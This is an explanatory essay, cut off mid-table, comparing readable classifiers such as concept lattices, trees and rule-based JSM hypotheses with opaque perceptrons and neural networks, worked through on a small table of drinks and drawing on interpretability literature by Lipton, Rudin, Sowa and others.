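# Readable symbolic structures and opaque neural networks as classifiers

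## What does it mean to read a classifier?

A classifier is a procedure that assigns an input to one of several classes. A spam filter sorts messages into wanted and unwanted, and a bank's scoring program sorts loan applicants into those likely to repay and those unlikely to. Each input is a list of features, which are recorded properties such as an applicant's number of late payments. A person can write a classifier by hand, but in machine learning a training program builds one from examples that somebody has already labelled with the right class. The program produces a stored object, called the model, which then classifies unlabelled inputs.

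Some of these stored objects are symbolic structures, which consist of statements about named features. A decision tree is a branching series of questions with a class at the end of each branch, and a rule set is a list of if-then statements. A type hierarchy orders categories by the relation "is a kind of", and a concept lattice does something similar but lets one category fall under several broader ones. Uta Priss writes in *Multilevel Approaches to Concepts and Formal Ontologies* that every representation could be called symbolic, but that AI researchers usually keep the word for symbols that people can comprehend and manipulate. Neural networks are not symbolic in this narrower sense.

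A neural network consists of weights, which are learned numbers by which the model multiplies its inputs. The simplest such classifier, the perceptron, multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. A neural network stacks such sums in layers. The results of one layer go through a non-linear step (turning every negative result into zero, for instance) and then serve as the inputs to the next layer. Without that step, the layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs come close to the recorded labels, and nobody writes down what a value in the middle layers stands for.

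### Seven drinks

Both kinds of model can start from the same data. *Building, Sharing, and Merging Ontologies*, John Sowa's survey of ways to organise categories for computers, includes a small table of drinks from a 1998 paper by Michael Erdmann. Erdmann was looking for ways to organise expert knowledge for a system that would help astronauts classify rocks. The last column, which contains the label for a classifier to learn, has been added to their table.

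| Drink | nonalcoholic | hot | alcoholic | caffeinic | sparkling | Label: contains alcohol or caffeine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herb tea | x | x | | | | no |
| Coffee | x | x | | x | | yes |
| Mineral water | x | | | | x | no |
| Wine | | | x | | | yes |
| Beer | | | x | | x | yes |
| Cola | x | | | x | x | yes |
| Champagne | | | x | | x | yes |

A cross means that the drink has the feature. Mineral water has no cross under "hot" because, as Erdmann explains, it is not normally hot. Deciding what is normal takes judgement, and the table leaves out exceptions such as iced coffee. Every classifier built from these rows, whatever its form, starts from such choices.

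The label depends on only two columns. If the drink is alcoholic, the label is yes; otherwise, if it is caffeinic, yes; otherwise, no. A perceptron can give the same answers with weights of 1 on "alcoholic" and "caffeinic", 0 on everything else, and a threshold of 0.5. A person picked these weights, and training would not necessarily produce such simple ones. The example is much easier than the problems a bank or a hospital deals with, but the right answer is known in advance, so one can check whether a person could recover it from a given model.

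Sowa notes in *Ontology* that the raw data behind a lattice of drinks is the kind one could also use for a neural network, and that each technique has advantages and disadvantages depending on how the result will be used. The advantage he names for the lattice method is that software can automatically merge the drinks lattice with a larger lattice of categories. Whether a person can understand the result is a separate question, and "is it interpretable?" is too vague to settle it.

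### Running it, understanding its parts, trusting its training

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton (2016) found that researchers repeatedly called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. He distinguished three properties that the word had been used to mean, and surveys still sort models by them.

A model is *simulatable* if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. For the drinks rule, that only requires looking at two columns. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, though he thinks the limits of human cognition keep the disagreement within several orders of magnitude. He also notes that the work needed for one prediction may not grow in proportion to the model's size. A decision tree with four thousand endpoints may need only twelve questions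 for any one input, so a clerk could run it on an applicant without ever having the whole tree in mind.

Simulatability therefore depends on a model's size at least as much as on its type. Lipton denies that linear models, rules or trees are interpretable by nature, and *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point about very large collections of simple rules. But according to *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019), even a neural network with a few dozen units can have far too many parameters and connections for a person to step through easily. Two fully connected layers of thirty units each have 900 weights between them.

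*Decomposability* means that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Lipton's example is a tree node that corresponds to a plain description such as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". In a linear model, one might describe each weight as the strength of the association between a feature and the label. Lipton warns against taking this description at face value, because a weight also depends on which other features are included. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the features include old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

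*Algorithmic transparency* concerns what one can prove about the training algorithm. Lipton writes that training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, even on unseen datasets. In 2016 he found no comparable guarantee for deep networks. Building a concept lattice does well by this standard, since the same table always yields the same lattice.

Later papers use this third term differently. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* takes it to mean understanding the procedure by which a model produces its output, such as finding the most similar past case and copying its class. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark that still uses Lipton's three headings, applies it to models whose mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. A neural network with published weights meets that definition if it is read literally, since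 anybody can follow the multiplications, but it would not meet Lipton's. His definition is more useful because it covers something that the other two properties leave out.

### Seeing the numbers is not enough

A small experiment in a blog post, *Interpretability in ML*, suggests that a person can simulate a model whose parts mean almost nothing to them. The experiment trained a decision tree of depth three to recognise images of digits from 784 raw pixel values. Anyone can run such a tree, since it takes three comparisons. But it is not clear why training chose those particular pixels to split on, and "is this pixel darker than that?" doesn't match how people think of a 4. A tree of the same size that used features such as the number of corners made more sense to a reader but got fewer digits right. This result is hard to square with *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a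 long survey of the field, which treats any model that a person can simulate as also having the other two properties, decomposability and algorithmic transparency, unless one builds that into the definitions.

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) tested separately whether people could compute a classifier's output by hand and whether they could answer "what if" questions about a changed input. The study turned decision trees, logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and neural networks into worksheets that required only arithmetic, with one page for each layer of the network. For the "what if" questions, participants saw their earlier answers but had no blank entries for redoing the calculation. Testing the two abilities separately was sensible, because someone who fills in every page correctly has seen all the numbers but may still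 not know which feature mattered.

A model is *readable* if a person can tell from its stored form why an input gets its class, and *opaque* if not, even when every number in it is in plain view. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" both for a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and for one that a company keeps proprietary. Publishing the file ends the secrecy but does not make the function easier to comprehend. Rudin also doubts that an all-purpose definition of interpretability is possible, since what helps a reader varies with the domain. For tables with meaningful columns, she thinks sparsity (few features, few rules) is often a good measure.

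### Explaining a model after the fact

People often explain an opaque model with a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of a decision that a separate method produces after training. It may be a sentence, a picture that highlights the influential parts of an image, a list of similar past cases, or a second, simpler model fitted to the first one's answers. Lipton considers such explanations useful. A doctor may find it informative to learn which earlier tumours a scan resembles, and the classifier loses no accuracy because it stays unchanged. He adds that human explanations are probably post-hoc too, since people may well decide by one process and explain by another. Such explanations can also mislead. In Lipton's example, people credit admissions decisions to "leadership" or "originality", which disguises discrimination.

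Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation of a classifier must be wrong for some inputs, because an explanation that always matched the classifier could replace it. An explanatory model that agrees with the classifier on 90% of inputs is wrong about the other 10%, and the person who receives an explanation usually cannot know whether their case is in that 10%.

An explanation can also agree with a classifier's answers while misdescribing how it reached them. Suppose somebody explains the answer for herb tea given by the tidy perceptron above, which has weights on "alcoholic" and "caffeinic", by the rule "nonalcoholic and without caffeine, therefore no". The rule matches the perceptron on all seven drinks, but the perceptron gives "nonalcoholic" a weight of zero. The explanation works only because the "nonalcoholic" column is the exact opposite of the "alcoholic" column. This is harmless with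 drinks, but Rudin describes the same problem in criminal justice, where a model might predict re-arrest from age and criminal history without using race. Because both features correlate with race in the data she has worked with, a rule about race could reproduce the predictions fairly well, and a defendant would hear a false account of the calculation. She proposes calling such explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends", which seems a fair description of most of them.

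A readable model avoids this problem because its explanation is the calculation itself. But as Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, an interpretable model shows how it reached a decision but not whether its criteria were reasonable.

### One decision or the whole model

Garouani and colleagues call an account of a single decision local and an account of the model's overall structure global. For example, "it is alcoholic" correctly explains why wine got a yes, but someone who took it as a description of the whole classifier would get coffee and cola wrong. Much confusion comes from offering one kind of account to a person who needs the other. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) concludes that most of the methods then available were, at best, locally reliable and globally misleading. Lipton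 gives an extreme case from image classifiers, whose decisions people explain by highlighting parts of the image. Changing a single pixel may make the highlighting look quite different.

Lipton's first two properties are both global. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) matches simulatability with understanding the entire model at once and decomposability with understanding it part by part. Its example of decomposability is the generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. A reader can study the curves one at a time, even when there are too many to keep in mind together.

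Different people need different accounts of a classifier. In a later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton mentions a rejected loan applicant who wants either to strengthen the next application or to contest a false premise. A local account may be enough for the applicant, provided it is true. Someone deciding whether to use the classifier at all needs to know how it treats untested inputs. In the same article, Lipton imagines an image classifier whose training pictures contained no orange objects except basketballs. It may learn to call everything orange a basketball, and it would still score well on new pictures from the same source.

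The drinks table leaves room for the same mistake. If every drink is either alcoholic or nonalcoholic, the five features allow sixteen combinations. The table contains only six of them, since beer and champagne have identical rows. A classifier that answers "no" only for drinks that are nonalcoholic, caffeine-free, and either hot or sparkling gets all seven drinks right, but it wrongly classifies tap water as containing alcohol or caffeine. No test on the seven rows could reveal this error, though a person who saw the classifier written out as a rule would probably notice it within a minute. Would the same person notice it in a lattice or a list of weights? If they had one of these stored forms without the table, what could they learn from it about why coffee gets a yes and herb tea a no?

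## How does a concept lattice turn a feature table into categories?

A reader could rebuild the drinks table from its concept lattice alone. The diagram also shows much of what separates coffee from herb tea, because coffee comes directly below herb tea and adds only the feature "caffeinic". The lattice does not include the labels, so turning it into a classifier takes another step, but it already contains the categories that the classifier will use, each described by named features.

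The method for building such a lattice is called formal concept analysis. In *Formal Concept Analysis as Mathematical Theory of Concepts and Concept Hierarchies*, Wille (2005) recalls that he introduced it in 1982 to make lattice theory, a branch of mathematics about ordered sets, concrete enough for people outside the field to use. In *Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval*, Ignatov (2017) finds the method's idea of a concept in the Port-Royal Logic of 1662, where a concept consists of the things that fall under it and the properties that those things share.

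### Eleven concepts from seven drinks

The starting point is a *formal context*, which is a table written as three sets (G, M, I). G contains the objects, here the drinks, and M contains the features. I contains a pair (g, m) for every cross in the table, meaning that object g has feature m. Two *derivation operators* lead from rows to columns and back. Ignatov, who takes his definitions from the 1999 textbook by Bernhard Ganter and Wille, writes both with a prime:

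- For a set A of drinks, A′ is the set of features that every drink in A has.
- For a set B of features, B′ is the set of drinks that have every feature in B.

A *formal concept* is a pair (A, B) for which A′ = B and B′ = A. The set of drinks A is its *extent* and the set of features B is its *intent*.

Herb tea and cola share only "nonalcoholic", so {herb tea, cola}′ = {nonalcoholic}. The drinks that have this attribute are herb tea, coffee, mineral water and cola. These four form an extent, but herb tea and cola alone do not, because two other drinks fit the same description. Applying the two operators in turn always completes a set in this way, and repeating the procedure adds nothing. Coffee and cola already form an extent, because they share "nonalcoholic" and "caffeinic" and no other drink has both.

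Ignatov's simplest procedure does this for every subset of the objects, or 128 subsets for seven drinks. It is quicker by hand to list each drink's features and keep taking the overlap of two sets until nothing new appears. The seven drinks have six different sets of features, since beer and champagne have the same ones. The overlaps add {nonalcoholic}, {sparkling}, {nonalcoholic, caffeinic} and the empty set. The last concept has all five features and no drinks.

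| Intent | Extent |
|---|---|
| (no features) | all seven drinks |
| nonalcoholic | herb tea, coffee, mineral water, cola |
| sparkling | mineral water, beer, cola, champagne |
| alcoholic | wine, beer, champagne |
| nonalcoholic, hot | herb tea, coffee |
| nonalcoholic, caffeinic | coffee, cola |
| nonalcoholic, sparkling | mineral water, cola |
| alcoholic, sparkling | beer, champagne |
| nonalcoholic, hot, caffeinic | coffee |
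| nonalcoholic, caffeinic, sparkling | cola |
| all five features | (no drinks) |

One concept lies below another if its extent is part of the other's extent. Equivalently, its intent includes the other's intent, so adding features never adds drinks. Wille's Basic Theorem states that the concepts of any table, in this order, form a complete lattice, which means that any collection of concepts has exactly one most specific concept above them all and exactly one most general concept below them all. The overlap of the intents of beer and mineral water is {sparkling}, which is what they have in common. To combine "nonalcoholic, hot" with "nonalcoholic, caffeinic", one takes the overlap of their extents, which is coffee.

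In the usual diagram, each concept is a circle, with more general concepts higher up and lines connecting neighbours. Each feature's name appears once, at the highest circle that has the feature, and each drink's name appears once, at the lowest circle that contains the drink. To find the features of cola, a reader starts at "cola", follows every line upwards and collects the feature names along the way. Doing this for each drink restores the whole table.

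Beer and champagne share a circle, which may be too coarse for some purposes. Sowa separates them by giving wine and champagne the feature "made from grapes" and beer the feature "made from grain". This adds three concepts (wine with champagne, champagne alone, beer alone), for a total of 14. He contrasts this with a method he traces to Leibniz, which forms every combination of the basic distinctions and would produce 64 categories (2⁶, from six yes-or-no features, treating "alcoholic" and "nonalcoholic" as one). Most of these would be empty, such as hot, caffeinic, sparkling drinks made from grapes. The number of concepts in a lattice depends on the data, though, and with an unfavourable table it can double with each added feature.

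Sowa also remarks that "nonalcoholic" is redundant and that removing it would leave the same lattice with one circle unlabelled. This is a mistake. Without that column, herb tea, coffee, mineral water and cola share no feature that the other drinks lack, so their concept disappears. The concept containing only mineral water and cola disappears too, because "sparkling" alone also fits beer and champagne. Nine concepts remain. The derivation operators use only the crosses in the table, so the absence of alcohol counts as a shared feature only if it has its own column. According to Kwuida and Ignatov's *On Interpretability and Similarity in Concept-Based Machine Learning* (2021), a column can be removed without changing the lattice's structure if some combination of other columns picks out exactly the same objects. No combination of the other four columns picks out the four nonalcoholic drinks.

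### Rules in the table and drinks outside it

The lattice also contains rules. An implication A → B holds in a table if every object that has all the features in A also has all those in B, or in symbols, if A′ ⊆ B′. On the diagram, a feature implies every feature whose name lies above it. "Nonalcoholic" lies above both "hot" and "caffeinic", so every drink in the table that is hot or caffeinic is nonalcoholic. If the only concept below two features is the empty one at the bottom, no object has both. The diagram therefore also shows that no drink in the table is both alcoholic and nonalcoholic, and that none is both hot and sparkling.

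Every other implication in the drinks table follows from these four. For example, no alcoholic drink is hot, because every hot drink is nonalcoholic. A smallest set of implications that yields all the rest is called the canonical base, or the Duquenne-Guigues base.

All four rules hold in the table, but some are more trustworthy than others. As Sowa notes, a drink that is both alcoholic and nonalcoholic is impossible, while one that is both hot and sparkling is only unlikely. The lattice does not distinguish between the two cases. The rules about hot and caffeinic drinks are false, because Irish coffee is hot, caffeinic and alcoholic. If one adds it as an eighth row, "hot" no longer implies anything, and the lattice grows from 11 concepts to 15. Small tables produce many accidental rules like these. In Ignatov's tutorial, a table of five students yields the rule that a student's mark determines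 their gender, which he attributes to coincidence.

*Attribute exploration* is a procedure for finding these accidents systematically, instead of relying on someone to think of an example like Irish coffee. Borchmann (2012), in *A General Form of Attribute Exploration*, describes the classical version, which starts from a table of examples and possibly some rules that an expert already accepts. A program looks for an implication that holds in the table but does not follow from the accepted rules, and shows it to the expert. If the expert accepts the implication, the program adds it to the rules. Otherwise, the expert gives a counterexample, which the program adds to the table as a new row. The procedure ends when no undecided implication is left.

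With the seven drinks, the program might first ask whether every hot drink is nonalcoholic. The expert gives Irish coffee as a counterexample and supplies its features. Irish coffee also refutes the rule about caffeinic drinks, so the program never asks about it. However, the new row suggests another rule, that every hot alcoholic drink is caffeinic, because Irish coffee is the only such drink in the table. The expert can refute this with mulled wine. When the program proposes that no drink is both alcoholic and nonalcoholic, the expert accepts the rule.

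Borchmann states that, with a finite set of features, the procedure always ends, the accepted rules imply exactly the implications the expert would confirm, and no procedure could reach this result with fewer accepted rules. The expert also never has to answer a question whose answer the program could have inferred, which matters because, as Borchmann points out, human experts may be expensive and impatient.

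These guarantees concern the expert's answers, which may be wrong. Borchmann defines a domain expert as someone who gives a counterexample to every rule they don't confirm, and whose counterexamples never conflict with a rule they do confirm. An expert who has never heard of any hot alcoholic drink can meet both conditions and still accept a false rule. *Towards Collaborative Conceptual Exploration* (2017) points out that the expert has to know about every feature and every possible object, and calls this impractical. Some variants therefore accept partial counterexamples. An expert can then refute the rule about hot drinks by saying that Irish coffee is hot and alcoholic, without saying whether it is sparkling.

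In *Verifiable Knowledge Expansion through Retrieval-Grounded Formal Concept Analysis*, Yang and Lee (2026) used language models in place of the expert. Their objects were rare diseases that involve ataxia, a loss of coordination, and their features were symptoms such as tremor. Using short definitions of the diseases, three small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters either accepted each proposed rule or looked for a disease that broke it. Yang and Lee compared the results with a curated table of 122 diseases and 160 symptoms, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if most of the accepted rules are right and few right ones are missing. The models scored between 0.22 and 0.30 when the exploration started from 10 symptoms, and between 0.25 and 0.41 when it started from 20.

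Much of the difficulty lay in filling in the table. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had an F1 score of 0.31 for the crosses when it only had to decide which symptoms to mark for each disease in the curated table. Yang and Lee explain that many of the curated symptoms never appear in the short definitions, and that a single wrong or missing cross can affect several rules. So these scores don't show how well a stronger model with fuller sources would do. The more useful product is probably the log, which names a disease beside each rejected rule for a specialist to check. It also records the models' inconsistencies. In one run, a version of Llama produced 132 contradictions with rules it had accepted earlier, and the procedure made no corrections as a result.

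### Trees, type hierarchies and inheritance

Trees, which are more familiar than lattices, give every category except the top one a single parent. In the drinks lattice, cola has two parents: "nonalcoholic, caffeinic" and "nonalcoholic, sparkling". A tree would have to put cola under only one, so a reader who looked under the other would not find it. Sowa notes that the only structures that are both trees and lattices are simple chains. A type hierarchy can be looser than either. It may give a category several parents, as long as no category is above itself. Unlike a lattice, it also doesn't need a single most specific category above each pair of categories.

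People mainly want inheritance from a type hierarchy, meaning that a category has all the features of the categories above it. The oldest known tree diagram, which the philosopher Porphyry drew in the third century, already works this way. In it, a body is a material substance, a living thing is an animate body, and, further down, a human is a rational, sensitive, animate, material substance. Nobody has to write "material" next to "human", because the path from substance to human already includes it. Sowa traces the modern rule of inheritance to Aristotle's syllogisms: if every animal is material and every human is an animal, then every human is material.

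Inheritance saves work, but it also spreads mistakes. Suppose someone builds a drinks hierarchy by hand, with "nonalcoholic" as a feature of "coffee". If they add espresso under "coffee", it correctly inherits "hot", "caffeinic" and "nonalcoholic". If they add Irish coffee there because of its name, it also inherits "nonalcoholic", which contradicts the recipe. Software can detect the conflict if somebody has also recorded that Irish coffee is alcoholic. The mistake arises because a drink's position in a hand-built hierarchy determines any features that nobody has entered separately. It cannot arise this way in a concept lattice, which places each drink according to its features.

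Hand-built hierarchies can also conflict. In Sowa's example, a mathematician makes "circle" a subtype of "ellipse" because a circle is an ellipse with equal axes, while some programmers do the reverse because ellipses need more complex code. Merging the two hierarchies produces an inconsistency. The concept lattice of a single table avoids such conflicts only because whoever chose the table's columns settled or overlooked them.

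The categories so far have been defined by features. Sowa also describes prototype-based hierarchies, in which each category has a typical member and a measure of distance. To classify something, one compares it with the typical member of each subcategory, chooses the nearest and repeats the comparison one level down. The measure of distance can change from category to category. A black cat and an orange cat are very similar as animals, but their colours matter more when comparing cats. In a category of black things, the black cat would be closer to a lump of coal than to the orange cat.

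Sowa suggests learning the distance measure from examples and lists neural networks as one way to do it. Using a neural network would make the classifier opaque, even though the diagram would be readable and have a plain English name for every category.

The document classifier in *Intrinsically Interpretable Document Classification via Concept Lattices* (Parakal and Kuznetsov, 2022) has a similar gap. It contains a concept lattice for each class of documents, with keywords as features, and a six-layer neural network predicts which concepts a new document belongs with. A user can see the keywords of the concepts that contributed most to the result. This helps, but the reason the network connected the document to those concepts remains in its weights, so "intrinsically interpretable" seems too strong.

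### Classifying by what the positive cases share

A lattice can also classify without a neural network. The best-known way is the JSM method, named after John Stuart Mill. In the nineteenth century, Mill proposed that if several instances of a phenomenon have only one circumstance in common, that circumstance is its cause or effect. Viktor Finn turned this into a formal procedure in the late 1970s. Later work restated the procedure in terms of formal concepts, which is how Kwuida and Ignatov describe it.

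One first builds concepts from the positive examples alone, which for the label "contains alcohol or caffeine" are coffee, wine, beer, cola and champagne. Each intent is a candidate rule because it lists everything that some group of positive drinks shares. One then discards any intent whose features all occur together in a negative example. Beer, cola and champagne share "sparkling", but mineral water is also sparkling and is a negative example. The remaining intents are called positive hypotheses, and one needs to keep only the smallest, here {alcoholic} and {nonalcoholic, caffeinic}. Negative hypotheses come from the negative examples in the same way.

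A new drink matches a hypothesis if it has all of that hypothesis's features. It gets a yes if it matches only positive hypotheses and a no if it matches only negative ones. If it matches both kinds, the result is contradictory, and if it matches none, the result is undetermined.

The drinks table has no usable negative hypothesis. Coffee is nonalcoholic and hot, like herb tea, and cola is nonalcoholic and sparkling, like mineral water. The only feature the two negative drinks share, "nonalcoholic", also fits both coffee and cola. The classifier therefore classifies the five positive drinks as positive but leaves herb tea and mineral water unclassified, even though their labels were given. Still water would also be unclassified, since its only cross would be under "nonalcoholic". Unlike coffee, herb tea has no caffeine, but the table has no column for "caffeine-free".

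Adding the feature "caffeine-free" solves this problem. Herb tea and mineral water now share {nonalcoholic, caffeine-free}, and no positive drink has both features, so still water gets a no. But wine, beer and champagne are also caffeine-free, so what they share grows from {alcoholic} to {alcoholic, caffeine-free}. Irish coffee, which used to get a yes for being alcoholic, now satisfies no hypothesis.

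Adding Irish coffee to the table as a positive example solves the problem. The alcoholic drinks then share only "alcoholic", and the caffeinic ones share only "caffeinic". The smallest hypotheses become {alcoholic} and {caffeinic} for yes and {nonalcoholic, caffeine-free} for no, which is how the label was defined. This result required one more column and one more row, and both had to come from someone who knew about drinks. Attribute exploration could have prompted the expert for the row but not the column, because the classical procedure works with a fixed set of features.

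The example also shows a weakness in the reasons the method gives. Before Irish coffee was added to the table, the rule that applied to coffee was "nonalcoholic and caffeinic", although being nonalcoholic has nothing to do with why coffee gets a yes. An intent includes every feature its objects share, relevant or not. Kwuida and Ignatov found the same problem when they separated birds from other animals in a collection of 101 species. Their only positive hypothesis was that a bird has feathers, lays eggs, has a backbone, breathes, has two legs and has a tail. They then calculated how much each feature contributed to classifying a chicken, using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. All six features contributed equally, although feathers alone would be enough to recognise a bird.

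A small credit-scoring example in the same article shows how the classifier handles insufficient or conflicting evidence. Eight applicants with known outcomes produce two positive hypotheses and three negative ones, which the classifier applies to four new applicants. A young woman with a high salary gets a positive result because "high salary" is itself a positive hypothesis. A middle-aged man with secondary education and a low salary gets a negative one. An older woman with higher education and an average salary fits no hypothesis. An older man's case is contradictory because he has a high salary but also secondary education, which counts against an applicant.

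Kwuida and Ignatov think that leaving such cases open may be especially valuable in medicine and finance, where a wrong decision can do serious harm. A perceptron with a single threshold would give all four applicants an answer, while the lattice classifier can pass two of them to a loan officer and show which rules conflicted or that none applied. *A Meta-Learning Algorithm for Interrogative Agendas* (2023) mentions majority voting as a fallback, which a lender could use to get an automatic answer every time, though it would lose most of this advantage.

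The classifier can give an answer even when the evidence is weak. In the credit example, one positive hypothesis describes a middle-aged woman with higher education and an average salary, which is the complete description of a single applicant. Another hypothesis, based on two people, counts being male and having a low salary against an applicant. Both are easy to question because they are written in words. But unless somebody adds a further test, the procedure treats a hypothesis based on one person the same as one based on a thousand.

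Testing the rules cannot recover a distinction that the columns leave out. Wille illustrates his method with a table of 22 English words for bodies of water and eight features, such as "natural", "running" and "temporary". The resulting lattice separates a canal from a lake and a lake from a puddle. But it places "trickle" and "river" at the same circle, along with eight other words for running water, because the table has no column for size. A town that used this lattice to decide where it needed a bridge would have to treat the two alike.

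## Why do weights learned from the same table say so little?

The lattice method could not classify herb tea until somebody added a column for "caffeine-free". A perceptron manages with the original five columns, because it answers no whenever a drink's features don't add up to enough. It can also do this in many different ways. The three perceptrons below all get the seven drinks right. Instead of comparing the weighted sum with a threshold, each one adds a fixed number called the *bias* and answers yes if the total is above zero. (A bias of −1 does the same job as a threshold of 1.)

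| Perceptron | nonalcoholic | hot | alcoholic | caffeinic | sparkling | bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | +2 | +2 | 0 | −1 |
| B | −2 | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| C | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +0.5 |

The totals are easy to check by hand. Still water, in the last row, is not one of the seven drinks and has a cross only under "nonalcoholic".

| Drink | Right answer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
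| Herb tea | no | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Coffee | yes | +1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Mineral water | no | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Wine | yes | +1 | +1 | +1.5 |
| Beer | yes | +1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Cola | yes | +1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Champagne | yes | +1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Still water | no | −1 | −1 | **+0.5** |

### One function, many weights

B gives "alcoholic" no weight at all, yet its totals match A's for all these drinks and for any drink one could add, as long as the drink is either alcoholic or nonalcoholic. In that case "nonalcoholic" equals 1 minus "alcoholic", and B's formula turns into A's:

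−2 × (1 − alcoholic) + 2 × caffeinic + 1 = 2 × alcoholic + 2 × caffeinic − 1

Sowa called the "nonalcoholic" column redundant, which is true for a perceptron but not for the lattice, which loses two concepts without it. This redundancy leaves the perceptron's weights undetermined, because adding any number to the weights of both "alcoholic" and "nonalcoholic" and subtracting it from the bias changes none of the totals. For example, subtracting 3 from both of A's weights gives −1 for "alcoholic", −3 for "nonalcoholic" and a bias of +2. Someone who looked only at the −1 would conclude that alcohol counts against a yes, although every alcoholic drink gets a yes.

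Training on the same table can produce different weights depending on the order of the rows. The oldest training rule for perceptrons starts with the weights and bias at zero and goes through the rows one at a time. After a wrong no, it adds 1 to the bias and to the weight of each feature the drink has. After a wrong yes, it subtracts 1 from the same numbers. It stops after a full pass without mistakes. Going through the drinks table from top to bottom, it ends with −1 for "nonalcoholic", +2 for "alcoholic", +2 for "caffeinic" and a bias of +1. Going from bottom to top, it ends with weights of −1, +1 and +2, in the same order, and a bias of 0, which is yet another way of writing A.

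Lipton's observation that training a linear model leads to a unique solution therefore needs the condition that the training method favours some weights over others that fit equally well. Many methods do, because they add a penalty for large weights. Among all the weightings with A's totals, a penalty on the squares of the weights is smallest with +1 for "alcoholic" and −1 for "nonalcoholic". A penalty on their absolute sizes, which people often use to get models with few features, is the same for A and B, since the absolute sizes add up to 4 in both. In either case, the way the weight is divided between the two columns doesn't depend on any fact about drinks.

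C has a different problem, because it really does compute a different function, and this can't be seen from the seven rows. Both of the "no" drinks happen to be hot or sparkling, so C can start every drink at +0.5 and subtract a point for either feature. Still water is neither, so it stays at +0.5 and C classifies it as containing alcohol or caffeine. The rule that misclassified tap water has the same flaw, but the flaw is probably harder to spot in C because it is in the bias, which belongs to no feature.

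A single weight is therefore a poor guide to importance. In C, "sparkling" has a weight of the same size as "alcoholic", though bubbles have nothing to do with the label. In B, "alcoholic" has a weight of zero, but adding alcohol to herb tea would still affect the result because the drink would lose its cross under "nonalcoholic". A weight gives the change in the total when one feature changes and all the others stay fixed, but in real inputs features often change together. The size of a weight also depends on the units. If a table recorded alcohol as a percentage instead of a fraction, the weight would need to be a hundred times smaller to have the same effect.

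### Weights that cancel noise

A weight can be large even when its feature has no connection with the label. The best-known account of this comes from neuroscience, where researchers train linear classifiers to infer from electrode recordings or brain scans what someone is doing or imagining, then draw the weights as a map of the brain. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, call it a widespread misconception that large weights mark the brain regions involved.

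Suppose one electrode picks up the signal of interest plus interference from the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first leaves only the signal, so the best weights are +1 and −1. The weights are equally large, even though the second electrode picks up none of the signal. According to Haufe and colleagues, one can infer from the weights only that at least one electrode carries the signal.

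In the next example, the channel that is uninformative on its own gets the larger weight. Channel 1 averages +1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, while channel 2 averages zero in both. Noise that raises channel 1 tends to lower channel 2, so adding twice channel 2 to channel 1 cancels much of it. The noise variance falls from 1.02 to 0.42, while the gap between the class averages stays at 3. This 1 to 2 weighting is optimal. The correlation with the correct class is 0.83 for channel 1 alone, 0.04 for channel 2 alone and 0.92 for the combination. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue and leave behind the tissue that should have been removed.

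To fix this, Haufe and colleagues propose multiplying the weights by the data's covariance matrix, a table of how much each pair of channels varies together. The result shows how strongly each channel varies with the classifier's output. For channel 2, it is −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0, as it should be. Brain researchers now use this step routinely, though with some caution. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* keeps only the absolute values of the transformed weights, because arbitrary factors such as the choice of class labels can still affect their signs.

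The same calculation works for drinks. Over the seven rows, the covariance with A's total is +0.24 for "alcoholic", −0.24 for "nonalcoholic", +0.16 for "caffeinic", −0.12 for "hot" and +0.04 for "sparkling". B has the same totals, so it gets the same five numbers, and the arbitrary difference between the two perceptrons disappears. But "hot" now has a negative value, although neither A nor B uses it. The value reflects the table, where one of the two hot drinks is a "no", a larger share than among all the drinks. This is useful to somebody who wants to learn about drinks or brains, but it would mislead somebody who asked why A said no to herb tea.

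### Adding a hidden layer

Some classifications are beyond any single weighted sum. Take the label "exactly one of alcoholic and sparkling", which fits wine, cola and mineral water but neither beer nor coffee. Let *a* and *s* be the weights of the two features and *b* the bias. A drink with neither feature must get a no, so *b* is at most zero, and a drink with both must also get a no, so *a* + *s* + *b* is at most zero. Added together, these say that *a* + *s* + 2*b* is at most zero. But *a* + *b* and *s* + *b* must each be above zero, which makes the same sum positive. (A perceptron could still get the seven rows right by using "hot", since every drink in the table with neither feature is hot. It would then fail on still water, as C does.)

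Two hidden units are enough to solve this. Each computes a weighted sum and applies *ReLU*, the step that turns negative results into zero. The output then adds up the units' values with weights of its own, and gives 1 for exactly one of the features and 0 otherwise. All four networks in this table do so:

| Version | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ReLU(alcoholic − sparkling) | ReLU(sparkling − alcoholic) | unit 1 + unit 2 |
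| Reordered | ReLU(sparkling − alcoholic) | ReLU(alcoholic − sparkling) | unit 1 + unit 2 |
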